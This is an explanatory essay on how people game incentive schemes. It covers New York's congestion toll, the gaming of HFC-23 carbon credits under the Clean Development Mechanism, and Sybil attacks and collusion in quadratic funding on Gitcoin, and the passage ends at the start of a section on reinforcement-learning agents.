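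By these numbers, $9 also seems to be less than the cost a car imposes. The MTA counted 73,000 fewer vehicles a day, and private cars saved about 103,000 hours, or 1.4 hours (worth $56) for each vehicle that stayed away. This calculation is crude because it combines two sources with different baselines, but even if only a fifth of the savings on unpaid trips were real, the figure would still be about $17. Tarduno's work gives a reason to charge less than the full external cost, since a higher toll diverts more traffic onto free roads, but in New York those roads seem to have become faster.

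Most of this evidence covers only the first few months. London's charge also reduced congestion at first, but congestion later returned to roughly its old level even as the charge rose, according to Inside Climate News' *NYC Congestion Pricing Is Improving Air Quality*.

### The dispute over air quality

Cook and colleagues found little effect on fine particles (PM2.5), which can damage the lungs and heart. But researchers at Cornell University reported that PM2.5 in the zone fell 22% over the first six months, and the MTA repeated that figure in its anniversary announcement.

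The Cornell team used 42 monitors and a statistical model that allowed for weather, wildfires and pollution blowing in from elsewhere. Cornell Keynotes' *Urban Congestion Pricing and Its Impact on Public Health* reports that the model projected pollution of 13.8 micrograms per cubic metre without the toll, compared with an actual 10.8. These figures are averages of each day's highest reading, but the team got similar results with daily averages. An outside expert told Inside Climate News that the paper was solid.

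The size of the fall in PM2.5 is hard to believe. The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) attributes about 14% of the city's PM2.5 emissions to traffic. Cutting traffic by 11% should therefore reduce emissions by about 1.5%, and removing every vehicle would reduce them by only 14%. Traffic probably accounts for more of the pollution on a busy Manhattan street, and the Cornell researchers suggest that fewer trucks and less bunching of traffic amplified the effect. But they also found a fall across the whole metropolitan area, most of which is far from the toll. Something else may have made the air cleaner in 2025, and the improvement may have been wrongly attributed to the toll in their model.

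The Health Department found no significant effect of the toll on pollution in the zone. It had a full year of data and a comparison site beside the Van Wyck Expressway, a busy highway where planners expected the toll to leave traffic unchanged. The result agrees with that of Cook and colleagues and is what one would expect from the traffic figures alone.

Lunsford (2026), in *Data*, reports that Columbia University and a local group, South Bronx Unite, found that air pollution rose by an average of 0.22 micrograms across 19 South Bronx monitors in the toll's first year. Residents had feared that trucks would detour through the area. But the Health Department found slightly higher pollution that summer in Connecticut and eastern Long Island too, so a regional change could explain the rise. The department's analysis also found that the toll had not made the air worse near the highways where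 people expected detours.

The dispute over air quality matters less to the case for the toll than readers of the headlines might think. Komanoff (2026), in *Congestion Pricing Was Never About Air Quality*, had valued the expected benefit from cleaner air at $50 million to $60 million a year, compared with more than $2 billion for time saved by drivers and transit users. Komanoff has long supported the toll, but the low figure for air quality doesn't make the toll look better.

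### Hidden plates and night deliveries

A selfish driver can respond to the toll by paying it, staying away, travelling at another time, or cheating. The toll for a large truck is $21.60 by day and $5.40 at night, and Streetsblog NYC's *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong* (2026) reports that it seems to have moved some deliveries to the night. The designers wanted this kind of avoidance because it frees road space when other people need it.

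Hiding or faking a number plate is gaming, since the driver escapes the charge and still adds to the traffic. If getting caught costs $3,000 in fines, fees and the loss of the vehicle, dodging a $9 toll pays unless the chance of being caught on a given day is above 0.3%. The actual incentive to evade is larger because the same plate also defeats speed cameras and other tolls. Sussman (2026), in *The Scofflaw Menace*, looked at a month of Port Authority lawsuits against toll evaders and found several who also drove dangerously in the city.

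State police seized more than 200 vehicles in a crackdown on such "ghost plates" at the Mario Cuomo Bridge, according to News 12's *Troopers seize more than 200 vehicles in ghost plates crackdown* (2026). The bridge is north of the city, well outside the zone, and the total includes only drivers who were caught, so it can't be used to work out what share of vehicles enters Manhattan without paying.

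Companies can avoid paying too. *NYC rideshare app might owe MTA millions in unpaid congestion pricing tolls* (Lewis, 2026) reports allegations against one rideshare app. Fining one company should be easier than chasing thousands of drivers, if the MTA can establish how many trips the company made.

### Poorer drivers and the courts

A flat charge takes a larger share of a poor driver's income than of a rich driver's. Drivers on low incomes get half off after their first ten trips in a month, so someone who drives in 20 times pays $135 instead of $180, which is only 25% less. Cook and colleagues found that trips to the zone sped up by 8% to 9% from neighbourhoods at every income level, but the same time saving can be worth different amounts to different drivers. Saving three minutes is worth $1 to someone who values their time at $20 an hour, much less than the $9 charge. Better subways and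 buses help poorer people who use them, but not a night-shift worker who has no practical alternative to driving.

In July 2026, a federal appeals court rejected two suburban counties' claims that the toll was discriminatory and restricted the right to travel, as Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing* reports.

The Trump administration has been trying to end the toll since February 2025, when it withdrew federal approval. Judge Lewis Liman ruled for the MTA in March 2026, and the administration appealed in June. *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon, 2026) reports that the administration's lawyers argue that the case belongs in a court for contract disputes and that an agency can reconsider its approvals anyway. On 24 November, Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026) quoted a newspaper report that a federal judge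 had rejected the administration's attempt to end the toll, though this may refer to the March decision. The toll was still in force.

This uncertainty weakens the incentive. A commuter can switch to the subway tomorrow, but is unlikely to sell a car or move house because of a toll that might disappear next year.

### Why it works on selfish drivers

The toll had little goodwill to crowd out, because few people were keeping their cars out of Manhattan as a favour to other drivers. In the terms of the token game, v was already close to zero. A $9 charge gives drivers a reason to stay out even if they don't care about congestion.

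It also helps that the MTA charges for crossing a boundary, which is easy to detect and closely tied to the harm. Cameras and tags record crossings cheaply enough to leave half a billion dollars a year after costs. Many drivers also have another way to travel. Subway trips into the zone rose by 9% in the first year, according to the MTA. In a city without good public transport, the same charge might raise plenty of money but remove very few cars.

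Voters still have to accept the charge, even if drivers need no public spirit to obey it. Only 29% of New York residents supported it just before it began. In Stockholm, support for a similar charge rose from 36% before it began to 66% a year later. Inside Climate News reports that recent polls show majority support in New York too.

To charge drivers, the MTA only has to record the cars that enter the zone. A subsidy for staying away would be much harder to run, because the MTA would have to know who would otherwise have driven, and anyone could claim to have been planning a trip.

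## Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

The Clean Development Mechanism, created under the Kyoto climate treaty, pays firms in developing countries for emitting less than they otherwise would have. It has the same problem as a subsidy for leaving the car at home, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the payment.

A firm receives one credit for each tonne its emissions fall below an estimated baseline, with other gases converted to the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Polluters in richer countries buy the credits to meet their own limits, so each credit allows a tonne of emissions elsewhere. A reduction is "additional" if it would not have happened without the credits. If a reduction isn't additional, selling the credit for it raises global emissions.

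Firms can collect such credits without changing anything. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) judged that about three-quarters of the credits from Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme for industrialised countries, were unlikely to represent additional emission cuts. They estimated that these credits may have added 600 million tonnes to global emissions. Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* reports that many projects were already under way when their developers noticed they could sell credits.

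Factories that destroyed a gas called HFC-23 had a more profitable option, which was to make more of the gas.

### What a tonne of refrigerant could earn

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of HCFC-22, which manufacturers use as a refrigerant and as a raw material for non-stick coatings. Each tonne of HCFC-22 usually comes with 10 to 40 kilograms of HFC-23, a waste rate of 1% to 4%. The scheme counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, an estimate from the 1990s. Before tax and the cost of destruction, a tonne of HCFC-22 therefore earned

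waste rate × 11,700 × credit price.

At a waste rate of 3%, that is 351 credits. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked* (2024) puts the average credit price in the early years at about €12, so the credits were worth about €4,200. The refrigerant itself was worth much less. In China its price fell during 2008 from 15,000 yuan a tonne (roughly €1,500) to 8,000 (roughly €800), according to a trade magazine cited in Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010).

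Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, estimated the running cost of destroying HFC-23 at $0.08 per credit, or about €20 for all 351 credits. A factory also needed an incinerator, which cost around $13.6 million according to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016). But even the smallest of the 12 projects in that study was expected to earn 2.1 million credits a year, worth €25 million.

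At the lower refrigerant price, the credits were worth more than the refrigerant if they sold for more than about €2.30 each. China took 65% of the credit revenue in tax, which raised the threshold there to about €6.70. In the 2012 financial year, Gujarat Fluorochemicals, India's largest producer, reported $187 million from credits and $15.5 million from refrigerant sales.

### Two caps, and how factories responded

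The officials who wrote the rules saw the danger early and added two caps. A factory could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual level between 2000 and 2004. The credited waste rate could not exceed 3% or the factory's lowest annual rate in those years, whichever was lower. Factories that had operated for less than three years in that period could not take part, so nobody could build a new one to earn credits.

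A payoff maximiser would produce up to the output cap and keep the waste rate at its cap, since a higher rate would lose raw materials without earning more credits and a lower rate would earn fewer. The scheme became public in 2003, but 2004 still counted towards the baseline, so factories could also try to inflate the caps. One unusually busy year was enough to raise the output cap. The waste cap was harder to manipulate because it was based on the year with the lowest waste rate.

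*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits, and that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. Carbon Market Watch's request to change the rules cites 163 monitoring reports, which show that eleven factories kept their waste rates at or just above the cap. Most factories' rates had varied much more before the scheme.

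The Changshu Haike factory in China had waste rates of 1.64% to 1.87% in 2002–2004. It stayed above its cap while it could earn credits, but its rate averaged 1.1% during five months when it had used up its allowance. A Mexican factory also wasted less when it could not earn credits. Another factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its output cap, then cut back or shut down until the next crediting year began on 1 May.

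These records show what the factories did and when, but not why. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001*, by the scheme's technical advisers, points out that waste rates also depend on how hard a factory is running and on the type and age of its catalyst. Changshu's output was normal during the five months, so how hard it was running doesn't explain its waste rate, though a new catalyst might. Only two monitoring periods fell entirely outside eligibility, so there is very little evidence of what factories would have done without credits. Chance is a much weaker explanation for why eleven factories settled just above their individual caps.

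Factories probably sold the extra refrigerant instead of releasing it. In *REV0186* (2010), Carbon Market Watch argued that these sales would displace production elsewhere. If the displaced production came from a rich-country factory that already destroyed most of its HFC-23, the credits paid for destroying gas that would never have reached the atmosphere.

### Russia removes the caps

Two Russian HFC-23 projects under Joint Implementation come closer to an experiment because the rules changed while they were running. They also had limits on how much waste gas could earn credits, but those limits ended in 2011. The factories then generated far more waste gas than they had ever reported, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. Waste rates had been around 1% before the projects began, and one factory's rose above 4%. That increase would quadruple the credits from the same amount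 of refrigerant.

Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss analysed the Russian data and found no matching increase in useful output, Cooling Post reports, so demand for the product can't explain the extra waste. Schneider told Climate Home News that the factories were essentially "damaging the climate for profit". That motive is still inferred, but the inference is stronger than in China because the waste rose when the rule changed, without a matching rise in output.

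### How gaming can leave the climate better off

A factory that produces extra HFC-23 and then burns all of it still emits less than one that burns none. But each credit it sells lets the buyer emit more, so total emissions can rise if the credits exceed the real reduction.

The scheme's outdated figure for HFC-23 left some room for error. By a 2007 estimate, a tonne of the gas warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but destroying it earned only 11,700 credits. Suppose a factory destroys all its HFC-23:

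| HFC-23 it would have released | HFC-23 credited | Real reduction (million tonnes of CO₂) | Extra emissions by buyers | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 1.48 | 1.17 | −0.31 |
| 100 tonnes | 120 tonnes | 1.48 | 1.40 | −0.08 |
| 100 tonnes | 150 tonnes | 1.48 | 1.76 | +0.28 |
| 150 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 2.22 | 1.17 | −1.05 |

Inflating the waste by 20% cancels three-quarters of the climate benefit, and inflating it by more than about 26% causes net harm. In the last row, the factory would have grown without the scheme, but the caps stop it from earning credits for the extra gas.

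Munnings and colleagues argue that critics had overlooked such under-crediting. The caps stayed fixed while the industry grew quickly, and the waste cap used each factory's best year. They compared the credits with three forecasts of what the 12 projects would have emitted without the scheme. The table gives their results in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. The last column adjusts them for the 11,700 credits that each tonne of HFC-23 actually earned.

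| Forecast of emissions without the scheme | Over-credited | Under-credited | Net change in emissions | Adjusted net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 170 | 52 | +118 | −11 |
| Intermediate | 88 | 88 | 0 | −129 |
| High | 3 | 506 | −503 | −632 |

They consider the intermediate forecast the most plausible and conclude that the projects had little net effect. With the adjustment, even the low forecast shows a small benefit.

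That conclusion depends heavily on forecast growth that nobody observed. The intermediate forecast relies on one expert's view of how much a typical factory might expand. All three forecasts start from each factory's emissions in 2002 and apply the same growth rate to every factory, so none allows for a factory cutting its waste as sharply as Changshu did. Munnings and colleagues also assume that the factories destroyed all their HFC-23, including the gas that earned no credits. The Methodologies Panel confirmed that some did, but Carbon Market Watch found signs that others vented it, as a selfish factory would to save the cost of burning it. The evidence doesn't establish either that the scheme damaged the climate overall or that it brought a large benefit.

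According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, the legal scholar Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that the HFC-23 credits would be worth €4.7 billion by 2012, while destroying the gas would cost about €100 million. Even if every credit had been genuine, buyers would have paid about 47 times the cost of destroying the gas.

### Why a charge would have worked differently

If a firm's baseline is fixed and outside its control, a subsidy and a charge give it the same reason to cut emissions. The subsidy pays

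credit price × (baseline − emissions),

while the charge costs

price × emissions.

Whether a firm is taxed on its emissions or paid to cut them, emitting one more tonne costs it the price of a tonne. But the subsidy rises with the baseline, which is the amount the firm would supposedly have emitted without it, so the firm gains by making its potential emissions look larger. The firm is paid only if it stays in business, so credits can also keep open a factory that would otherwise have closed.

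Without a cap, a factory that raises its waste rate from 1.1% to 3% earns about €2,650 more per tonne of refrigerant at €12 a credit. Under a charge of €12 per tonne of carbon dioxide, it would burn the HFC-23 at either waste rate, and the extra waste would cost it about €13. Like New York's toll, such a charge needs no baseline. But the Kyoto treaty set no emission limits for developing countries, so its members had no agreed way to charge these factories, whereas the factories willingly signed up for a subsidy.

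Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argues that better baselines would not solve the problem, because regulators can't credibly refuse to issue credits. Suppose a factory is worth running only if it earns credits, and emits 100 units without an incinerator or 5 with one. The regulator would prefer that it never opened. Once it is running, though, withholding credits means 100 units of emissions instead of 5, so the regulator issues them. The owner expects this and opens the factory. However, regulators kept new HCFC-22 factories out of the scheme, so they could commit to some refusals.

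### Benchmarks, bans and a duty to destroy

The scheme's board suspended the HFC-23 rules in 2010 and lowered the maximum credited waste rate from 3% to 1% in November 2011. Carbon Market Watch had proposed 0.2%. At €12 a credit, the difference is large:

| Credited waste rate | Credits per tonne of HCFC-22 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 351 | €4,212 |
| 1% | 117 | €1,404 |
| 0.2% | 23 | €281 |

No factory in the data had a waste rate below 1%, so a 1% benchmark removes the reward for wasting more. Factories are still rewarded for making more refrigerant, because €1,404 is well above the 2008 low of about €800. With a 0.2% benchmark, the credits would add much less to the value of each tonne but would still easily cover the roughly €20 needed to destroy the gas.

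The European Union, the largest market, went further and voted in January 2011 to ban HFC-23 credits from its carbon market starting in April 2013. New Zealand and others also banned them, and prices collapsed. Many companies then threatened to release the gas, although they had already made profits. The EU kept its ban despite this threat, which was the same one as in Calel's game.

Governments moved towards paying for equipment and requiring its use. In 2013 the fund that supports the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to give China $385 million for the first stage of phasing out HCFC production. The deal led to 13 new facilities for destroying HFC-23. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the treaty has required countries that ratify it to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable". By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment,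 according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). A factory under this duty has no reason to generate more waste, but it can save money by not burning the gas and falsely reporting that it did.

Atmospheric measurements suggest that much of the gas still escapes. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, estimate that the world emitted 14,200 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023. That is 16% below the 2018–2019 peak, but 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes more than official reports imply. Eastern China alone emitted about 5,600 tonnes, while China reported 900 for the whole country.

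In September 2026 a Chinese official said that the country had destroyed 17,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year over the previous five years (张, 2026, *La Chine dépasse ses objectifs de réduction des gaz à effet*). China reported generating about 19,000 tonnes in 2023. If all of eastern China's emissions came from those 19,000 tonnes, China can have destroyed at most about 13,700 tonnes that year. However, some emissions may come from other industrial processes, and Montzka and colleagues could not determine whether factories destroy less than they report or scientists have missed a source.

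Reported and measured emissions agreed well from 1995 to 2014, including years when factories in the credit scheme destroyed nearly 10,000 tonnes. Credited destruction therefore seems to have been real, even if some of the gas existed only because of the credits. Factories had to prove they had burned the gas before they could sell a credit, and the scheme verified their records. The gap opened in 2015, after the credits lost most of their value, but this timing doesn't prove that weaker verification caused it. Finding the missing emissions will take more monitoring stations, because no regional estimates since 2019 cover India, Russia or the United States.

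## Quadratic funding: a matching rule meant to make selfish giving efficient

The HFC-23 credits went wrong because factories could influence the figures that determined their payments. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, the designer tries to rule out such responses before a scheme starts. The designer assumes that all players will maximise their own payoff, and looks for rules that make the best outcome for the group an equilibrium.

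Public goods are a hard case because people can gain by misreporting how much they value them. To supply the right amount of street lighting, a town has to know what lighting is worth to each resident. Residents understate that value if they pay according to what they report, but if their payment doesn't depend on their report, those who want more lighting overstate it.

### Taxes that reward honesty

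In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a tax that removes both temptations. Suppose three neighbours are considering a streetlight that costs 90 tokens, or 30 each. Each neighbour reports how much the light is worth to them, and they build it if the reports add up to more than 90. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays an extra tax equal to what the change costs the other two.

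| Neighbour | Value of the light | Gain after paying 30 | Combined gain of the other two | Extra tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +30 | −15 | 15 |
| B | 35 | +5 | +10 | 0 |
| C | 10 | −20 | +35 | 0 |

Without A, the other two would not build the light, so A pays 15. Exaggerating how much A values the light wouldn't change that tax, and understating it could only prevent the light from being built. C could block the light by claiming that it would do great harm, but would then pay 35 to avoid a loss of 20.

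But the 15 tokens have to leave the group. If B and C shared them, C could claim that the light was worth nothing, which would raise A's tax to 25 and C's share from 7.5 to 12.5. The tax also fails if people collude. If A and B both claim a value of 100, neither changes the decision alone, so A pays no tax.

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) credits Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont with showing that only taxes of this kind make honesty each person's best choice whatever others do. Because these taxes generally don't balance the budget, no rule can guarantee honesty, efficient supply and a balanced budget together.

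In 1977, Groves and John Ledyard proposed a rule that balances the budget but doesn't guarantee that honesty is each person's best strategy. Each person proposes an addition to the total amount of the public good. Everyone pays an equal share of the cost, plus a penalty for differing from the average of the others' proposals. A further adjustment makes the payments add up to the cost. The equilibrium is efficient, but each person's best proposal depends on what the others propose. Participation also has to be compulsory, because the rule can leave some people worse off.

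Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, tested this rule on 20 Caltech students in groups of five. The researchers set how much money each student would earn from each amount of the public good, and for one student in each group the good was a nuisance. Every group played about 25 paid rounds with a weak penalty and 25 with one 100 times as strong.

| | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
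|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Rounds with the efficient amount | 28% | 47% |
| Individual choices that matched the equilibrium | 38% | 80% |

These results are impressive for a rule so complicated that explaining it takes three-dimensional payoff tables, but the strong penalty also made the equilibrium easier to find. Under the weak penalty, equilibrium required each of the five students to propose a specific amount between −1 and 3 units, depending on their preferences. Under the strong penalty, it required all of them to propose exactly one unit, so copying one another worked about as well as calculating. The students also knew exactly how much the public good was worth to them, whereas residents choosing street lighting don't have that information.

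### The square of the sum of the square roots

Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the economists Hitzig and Weyl gave up the balanced budget instead. In their scheme, people donate to whichever projects they like and a sponsor adds matching money. Each project receives

(√first donation + √second donation + …)².

| Donations | Sum of square roots | Project receives | Sponsor pays |
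|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Four of 25 | 20 | 400 | 300 |
| One hundred of 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 |

To see why the rule might work, let S be the sum of the square roots of the donations, so that the project receives S². If a donor who has given c gives a little more, S rises by 1/(2√c) per unit given, and funding rises by 2S per unit of S. Each extra unit from this donor therefore adds S/√c to the project's funding, which is 4 units when there are four equal donors.

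A selfish donor keeps giving until the last unit brings them a benefit of exactly one unit:

marginal benefit × S/√c = 1, or marginal benefit = √c/S.

Each donor's marginal benefit, meaning what they gain from one more unit of project funding, thus equals the square root of their contribution divided by the sum of all donors' square roots. These shares add up to one, so an extra unit of funding is worth one unit to the donors as a group. This equals its cost, which is the condition for efficient supply. Without matching, donors would stop giving once an extra unit was worth no more than one unit to any single donor, however many others would also benefit.

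Suppose four residents each get a benefit of 10√F from a park that receives F in funding. Net welfare is their total benefit minus everything spent on the park, including the sponsor's money:

| Matching | Total donations | Park receives | Total benefit | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 200 | 175 |
| One-to-one | 50 | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| Quadratic | 100 | 400 | 800 | 400 |

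Funding of 400 gives the highest net welfare. A three-to-one match would also reach it, but the sponsor would need to know that exactly four people benefit, and by the same amount. Ordinary matching schemes set ratios more or less arbitrarily. Buterin and colleagues cite New York City, which matched small donations to political candidates six-to-one up to $175. The quadratic rule adjusts the ratio to the number of donors and the size of their gifts.

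### What the proof takes for granted

With equal donations, the sponsor pays 75% of the total if there are four donors and 99% if there are 100, so it needs a great deal of money. The rule is therefore mainly a way to find out how people want a sponsor to spend its money, rather than a way to raise money. If taxes pay for the match, donors may give less to keep their taxes down.

Donors need to know what a project is worth to them and, usually, what others will give, because the effect of an extra unit depends on S. The park example is an exception, since the best gift there is 25 whatever the others give. Donors must also decide independently, care only about their own benefit, and donate from one account each.

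The last assumption is the easiest to break. A donor who gives 100 units from one account brings the project 100 units, but the same donor can bring it 10,000 by opening 100 accounts and giving one unit from each. If the project is the donor's own, the donor gets the 100 units back plus 9,900 from the sponsor.

Limiting the match doesn't remove the incentive to pose as several donors. Buterin and colleagues suggest paying a project only a fraction α of the quadratic amount, plus a fraction 1 − α of the plain donations. At α = 0.1, a fraudster posing as 20 people nearly triples their money, and two accounts are enough to make a profit, since two donations of 50 bring in 110. Buterin and colleagues calculate that the fraudster only doubles their money and that fraud is profitable only with more than ten accounts, but they leave out the share of plain donations that the project also receives.

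Real people can do the same by colluding. If 100 people each give $1,000 at α = 0.1 to a project that secretly returns its funding to them, each gets back roughly $10,000. Buterin and colleagues point out that such a cartel is itself a social dilemma, because a member who gives nothing but still takes an equal share ends up about $800 better off than if they had donated. The cartel can prevent this by paying members only after they have donated, which is easy to check if donations are public.

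### Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a platform that mainly funds open-source software for Ethereum, has been the rule's main testing ground. Sponsors provide a fixed pool for each funding round. Gitcoin works out each project's quadratic match and scales all the matches up or down to fit the pool. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* (dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues) reports that Gitcoin's first round distributed $38,000 in 2019 and its fifteenth $4.4 million. Later rounds were smaller. Gitcoin puts two of its 2024 rounds at about $2.2 million and $933,000, and reports distributing $1.4 million in a 2025 round that combined several methods.

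*How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding* (Jiajia, Lessa Bernardineli and Emmett, 2022) describes several forms of gaming, including an open offer to pay real people for donating and donors who split a gift among fake accounts. Users reported around 35 suspected cases in Gitcoin's eighth round. The paper also describes the risk that a project could divide itself into several small ones to hide this kind of coordination, though nobody had yet reported a case.

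A quadratic funding round can attract donors who aren't after the matching money. In June 2023, Gitcoin ran a round with a pool of $20,000 to reward people who had helped its community. It had hoped for $2,000 in donations but received $82,968 from 17,021 donors. Gitcoin then found significant evidence that over half of them were "airdrop farmers". Cryptocurrency projects sometimes give free tokens, called an airdrop, to people who used related services earlier. Farmers make small transactions on many services in the hope of qualifying. Many of these donors also turned out to be bots. One of the organisers said in Gitcoin's *Citizens Round* (2023) that there were no plans for an airdrop for donors.

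The farmers spent real money on real projects, and a payoff maximiser who expects a token worth $10 is right to donate $1.45, the average contribution. But under the rule, each donation counts as a sign that the donor values the project. Projects can exploit this by hinting at an airdrop. An organiser of rival funding rounds wrote in *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* that projects which promised donors free tokens were more successful, both on Gitcoin and elsewhere.

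Gitcoin had little to gain from admitting that half its donors were farmers, which makes the finding more believable. But it inferred their motives from transaction patterns and gave no estimate of how often this method is wrong. The farmers' effect on the results is also uncertain. The organisers created the round with three people in mind. Two of them, Carl Cervone and Carlos Melgar, received $297 and $94 in matching funds, while four better-known projects received $2,000 each. In *Overall Learnings from GCP-004 and Gitcoin Citizens Round #2 Results*, two of the organisers, Umar Khan and krrisis, blame both the farmers and the projects' famous brands for this.

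The next round attracted only 1,350 donors. Khan and krrisis thought it mostly rewarded the right people, but self-interest may have influenced their judgement, since the work they praised included running the round.

### When donors care about one another

Independent research on Gitcoin is scarce. The most thorough recent study, by Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, is only partly independent, because Weyl co-invented the rule and one of the three worked part-time for Gitcoin during some of the research. Six of eight volunteer managers of funding rounds told the researchers that the rule favoured the most popular projects, and many called it a popularity contest. Donors rarely have time to compare dozens of projects, so they support names they recognise. Advertising can be an easier way for a project to raise more money than improving its work.

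Miller and colleagues also proved that the rule overfunds projects if donors care about one another. Suppose each of the four residents in the park example values the others' benefits half as much as their own. Each then gives 156 instead of 25. The park receives 2,500 but is worth only 2,000 to the group, so net welfare is −500. Without matching, the same residents would give a total of 156, and net welfare would be 344. The rule overfunds the park because the match is designed for selfish donors, and these residents' sympathy already solves much of the free-rider problem.

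Quadratic funding can become wasteful as people become kinder, whereas most incentives in this field become safer because their designers assumed people would be selfish. When the matching pool is fixed, a large, friendly group cannot make the sponsor spend more overall, but it can still cause waste by taking matching money away from smaller groups whose projects are worth more.

### Defences and what they cost

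Gitcoin's main defence against fake accounts is Passport, an identity check that scores donors on evidence such as social media accounts, past transactions and biometric checks. In two rounds in October 2025, donors needed a score above 50 or more than 15 of these "stamps" to have their gifts matched. In *Identity Infrastructure*, Gitcoin's co-founder Owocki (2026) reports that Passport cut suspicious activity by roughly 60%, but that figure can include only activity Gitcoin recognises as suspicious. A stamp shows that someone controls an account but doesn't rule out their controlling others. Owocki also expects AI to keep making convincing fake identities cheaper.

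Identity checks restore the assumption of one account per person, but exclude people who can't or won't prove who they are. The proof of efficiency then no longer holds for the whole community, because it leaves out the benefits to those people. Other ways to keep out fake accounts also exclude people. Requiring a deposit for each account shuts out people with little money, while an attacker can borrow the deposit. Registering voters in advance is more reliable but puts many people off.

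*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) suggests how much these checks matter in quadratic voting, a related rule under which a person's votes equal the square root of the tokens they commit. The study calculates that if five blockchain organisations adopted this rule without checking identities, an attacker could match the honest vote for between $6,400 and $74,900 by splitting tokens among many accounts. Matching it under one vote per token would cost 1,172 to 4,039 times as much. Charging for each account would help, but by the study's formula, making an account 100 times as expensive cuts the attacker's votes per dollar only tenfold. These calculations use past votes, so they don't account for the additional honest voters a visible attack might bring out.

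Even perfect identity checks don't stop collusion. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that two genuine voters who favour different projects can each gain 41% more voting power under quadratic voting by splitting their votes equally between both projects.

Gitcoin therefore also discounts donors who seem to act together. Squaring the sum of the donations' square roots gives the total donated plus 2 × √(first gift × second gift) for each pair of donors, so the match comes entirely from pairs. Gitcoin's earlier method reduced the match for pairs who supported many of the same projects. *Pairwise coordination subsidies* reports that Gitcoin used this method in the official results of its seventh round. The newer method, cluster matching, groups donors by the projects they support and pays a match only when people in one group and people outside it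 back the same project.

Miller and colleagues designed cluster matching and found in simulations that it produced higher welfare than the original rule. Between late 2023 and their study, 32 of Gitcoin's 38 rounds used it, alone or combined with the original rule. All eight managers considered it an improvement. But it no longer guarantees that selfish donors will reach the efficient amount, and it can't distinguish collusion from independent agreement. One manager complained that it penalised donors who had independently recognised the same good projects.

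It also creates a new way to game the system. Miller and colleagues rejected one version because colluding donors could appear unrelated if each made small gifts to a different set of other projects. The final version still gives donors a reason to spread their money, which one manager welcomed because it brought in more donations. But a donor who gives to five projects only to get a match for one is again misrepresenting what they value.

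An honest project can lose a lot of matching money. In one of the October 2025 rounds, the project Recon ranked fifth for donations and thirteenth for number of donors, but only 28th for matching money. When its co-founder asked why, the organisers replied that only nine of its donations, worth about $150, had qualified for a match. Four of those came from people who had given to no other project, and cluster matching gives such donations little weight.

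Limits on matching money protect the sponsor most directly. Buterin and colleagues show that if the sponsor pays a fraction α of the full match, large projects are all underfunded to roughly the same degree, so the money is still spread sensibly among them. A cap on each project's match doesn't preserve this balance. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) lists ten projects that reached the $10,000 cap and together took half of a $200,000 pool, although one had about 600 donors and another had 29. Once a project reaches its cap, further donations bring no match, so donors face the original free-rider problem again.

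The cap also indicates how expensive a fake identity would have to be to make fraud unprofitable. The project with 29 donors received $345 in matching money per donor. Someone who got a worthless project past Gitcoin's reviewers and imitated 29 varied, verified donors would profit unless each identity cost about that much to fake.

Encrypted voting tackles bribery by hiding who supported what, so a briber can't confirm that people did as they were told. The cartel described earlier therefore has no safe way to pay its members. Gitcoin used this method for one part of its 2025 programme, but dwddao and colleagues say it is still too awkward for very large groups. Encryption also hides donations from outsiders who might have spotted fake accounts, so they have to trust whoever decides which donors are real.

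## Incentives set by machine learning

The quadratic rule rests on a proof about selfish, independent donors, and it had problems when Gitcoin's donors behaved in ways the proof didn't cover. Researchers have also tried using programs to search for incentives by testing many of them on players who respond to each one. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. After enough repetitions, it plays in whatever way has scored highest, without being told how to play.

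If four such programs learn the token game separately, every adjustment moves each one towards free-riding, because withholding tokens always earns a higher score. Each learns only from its own score, so the losses it causes the others don't affect what it learns. Perolat (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used learners like these to study shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. Later researchers let the learners change one another's scores.

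### Learning to pay another learner

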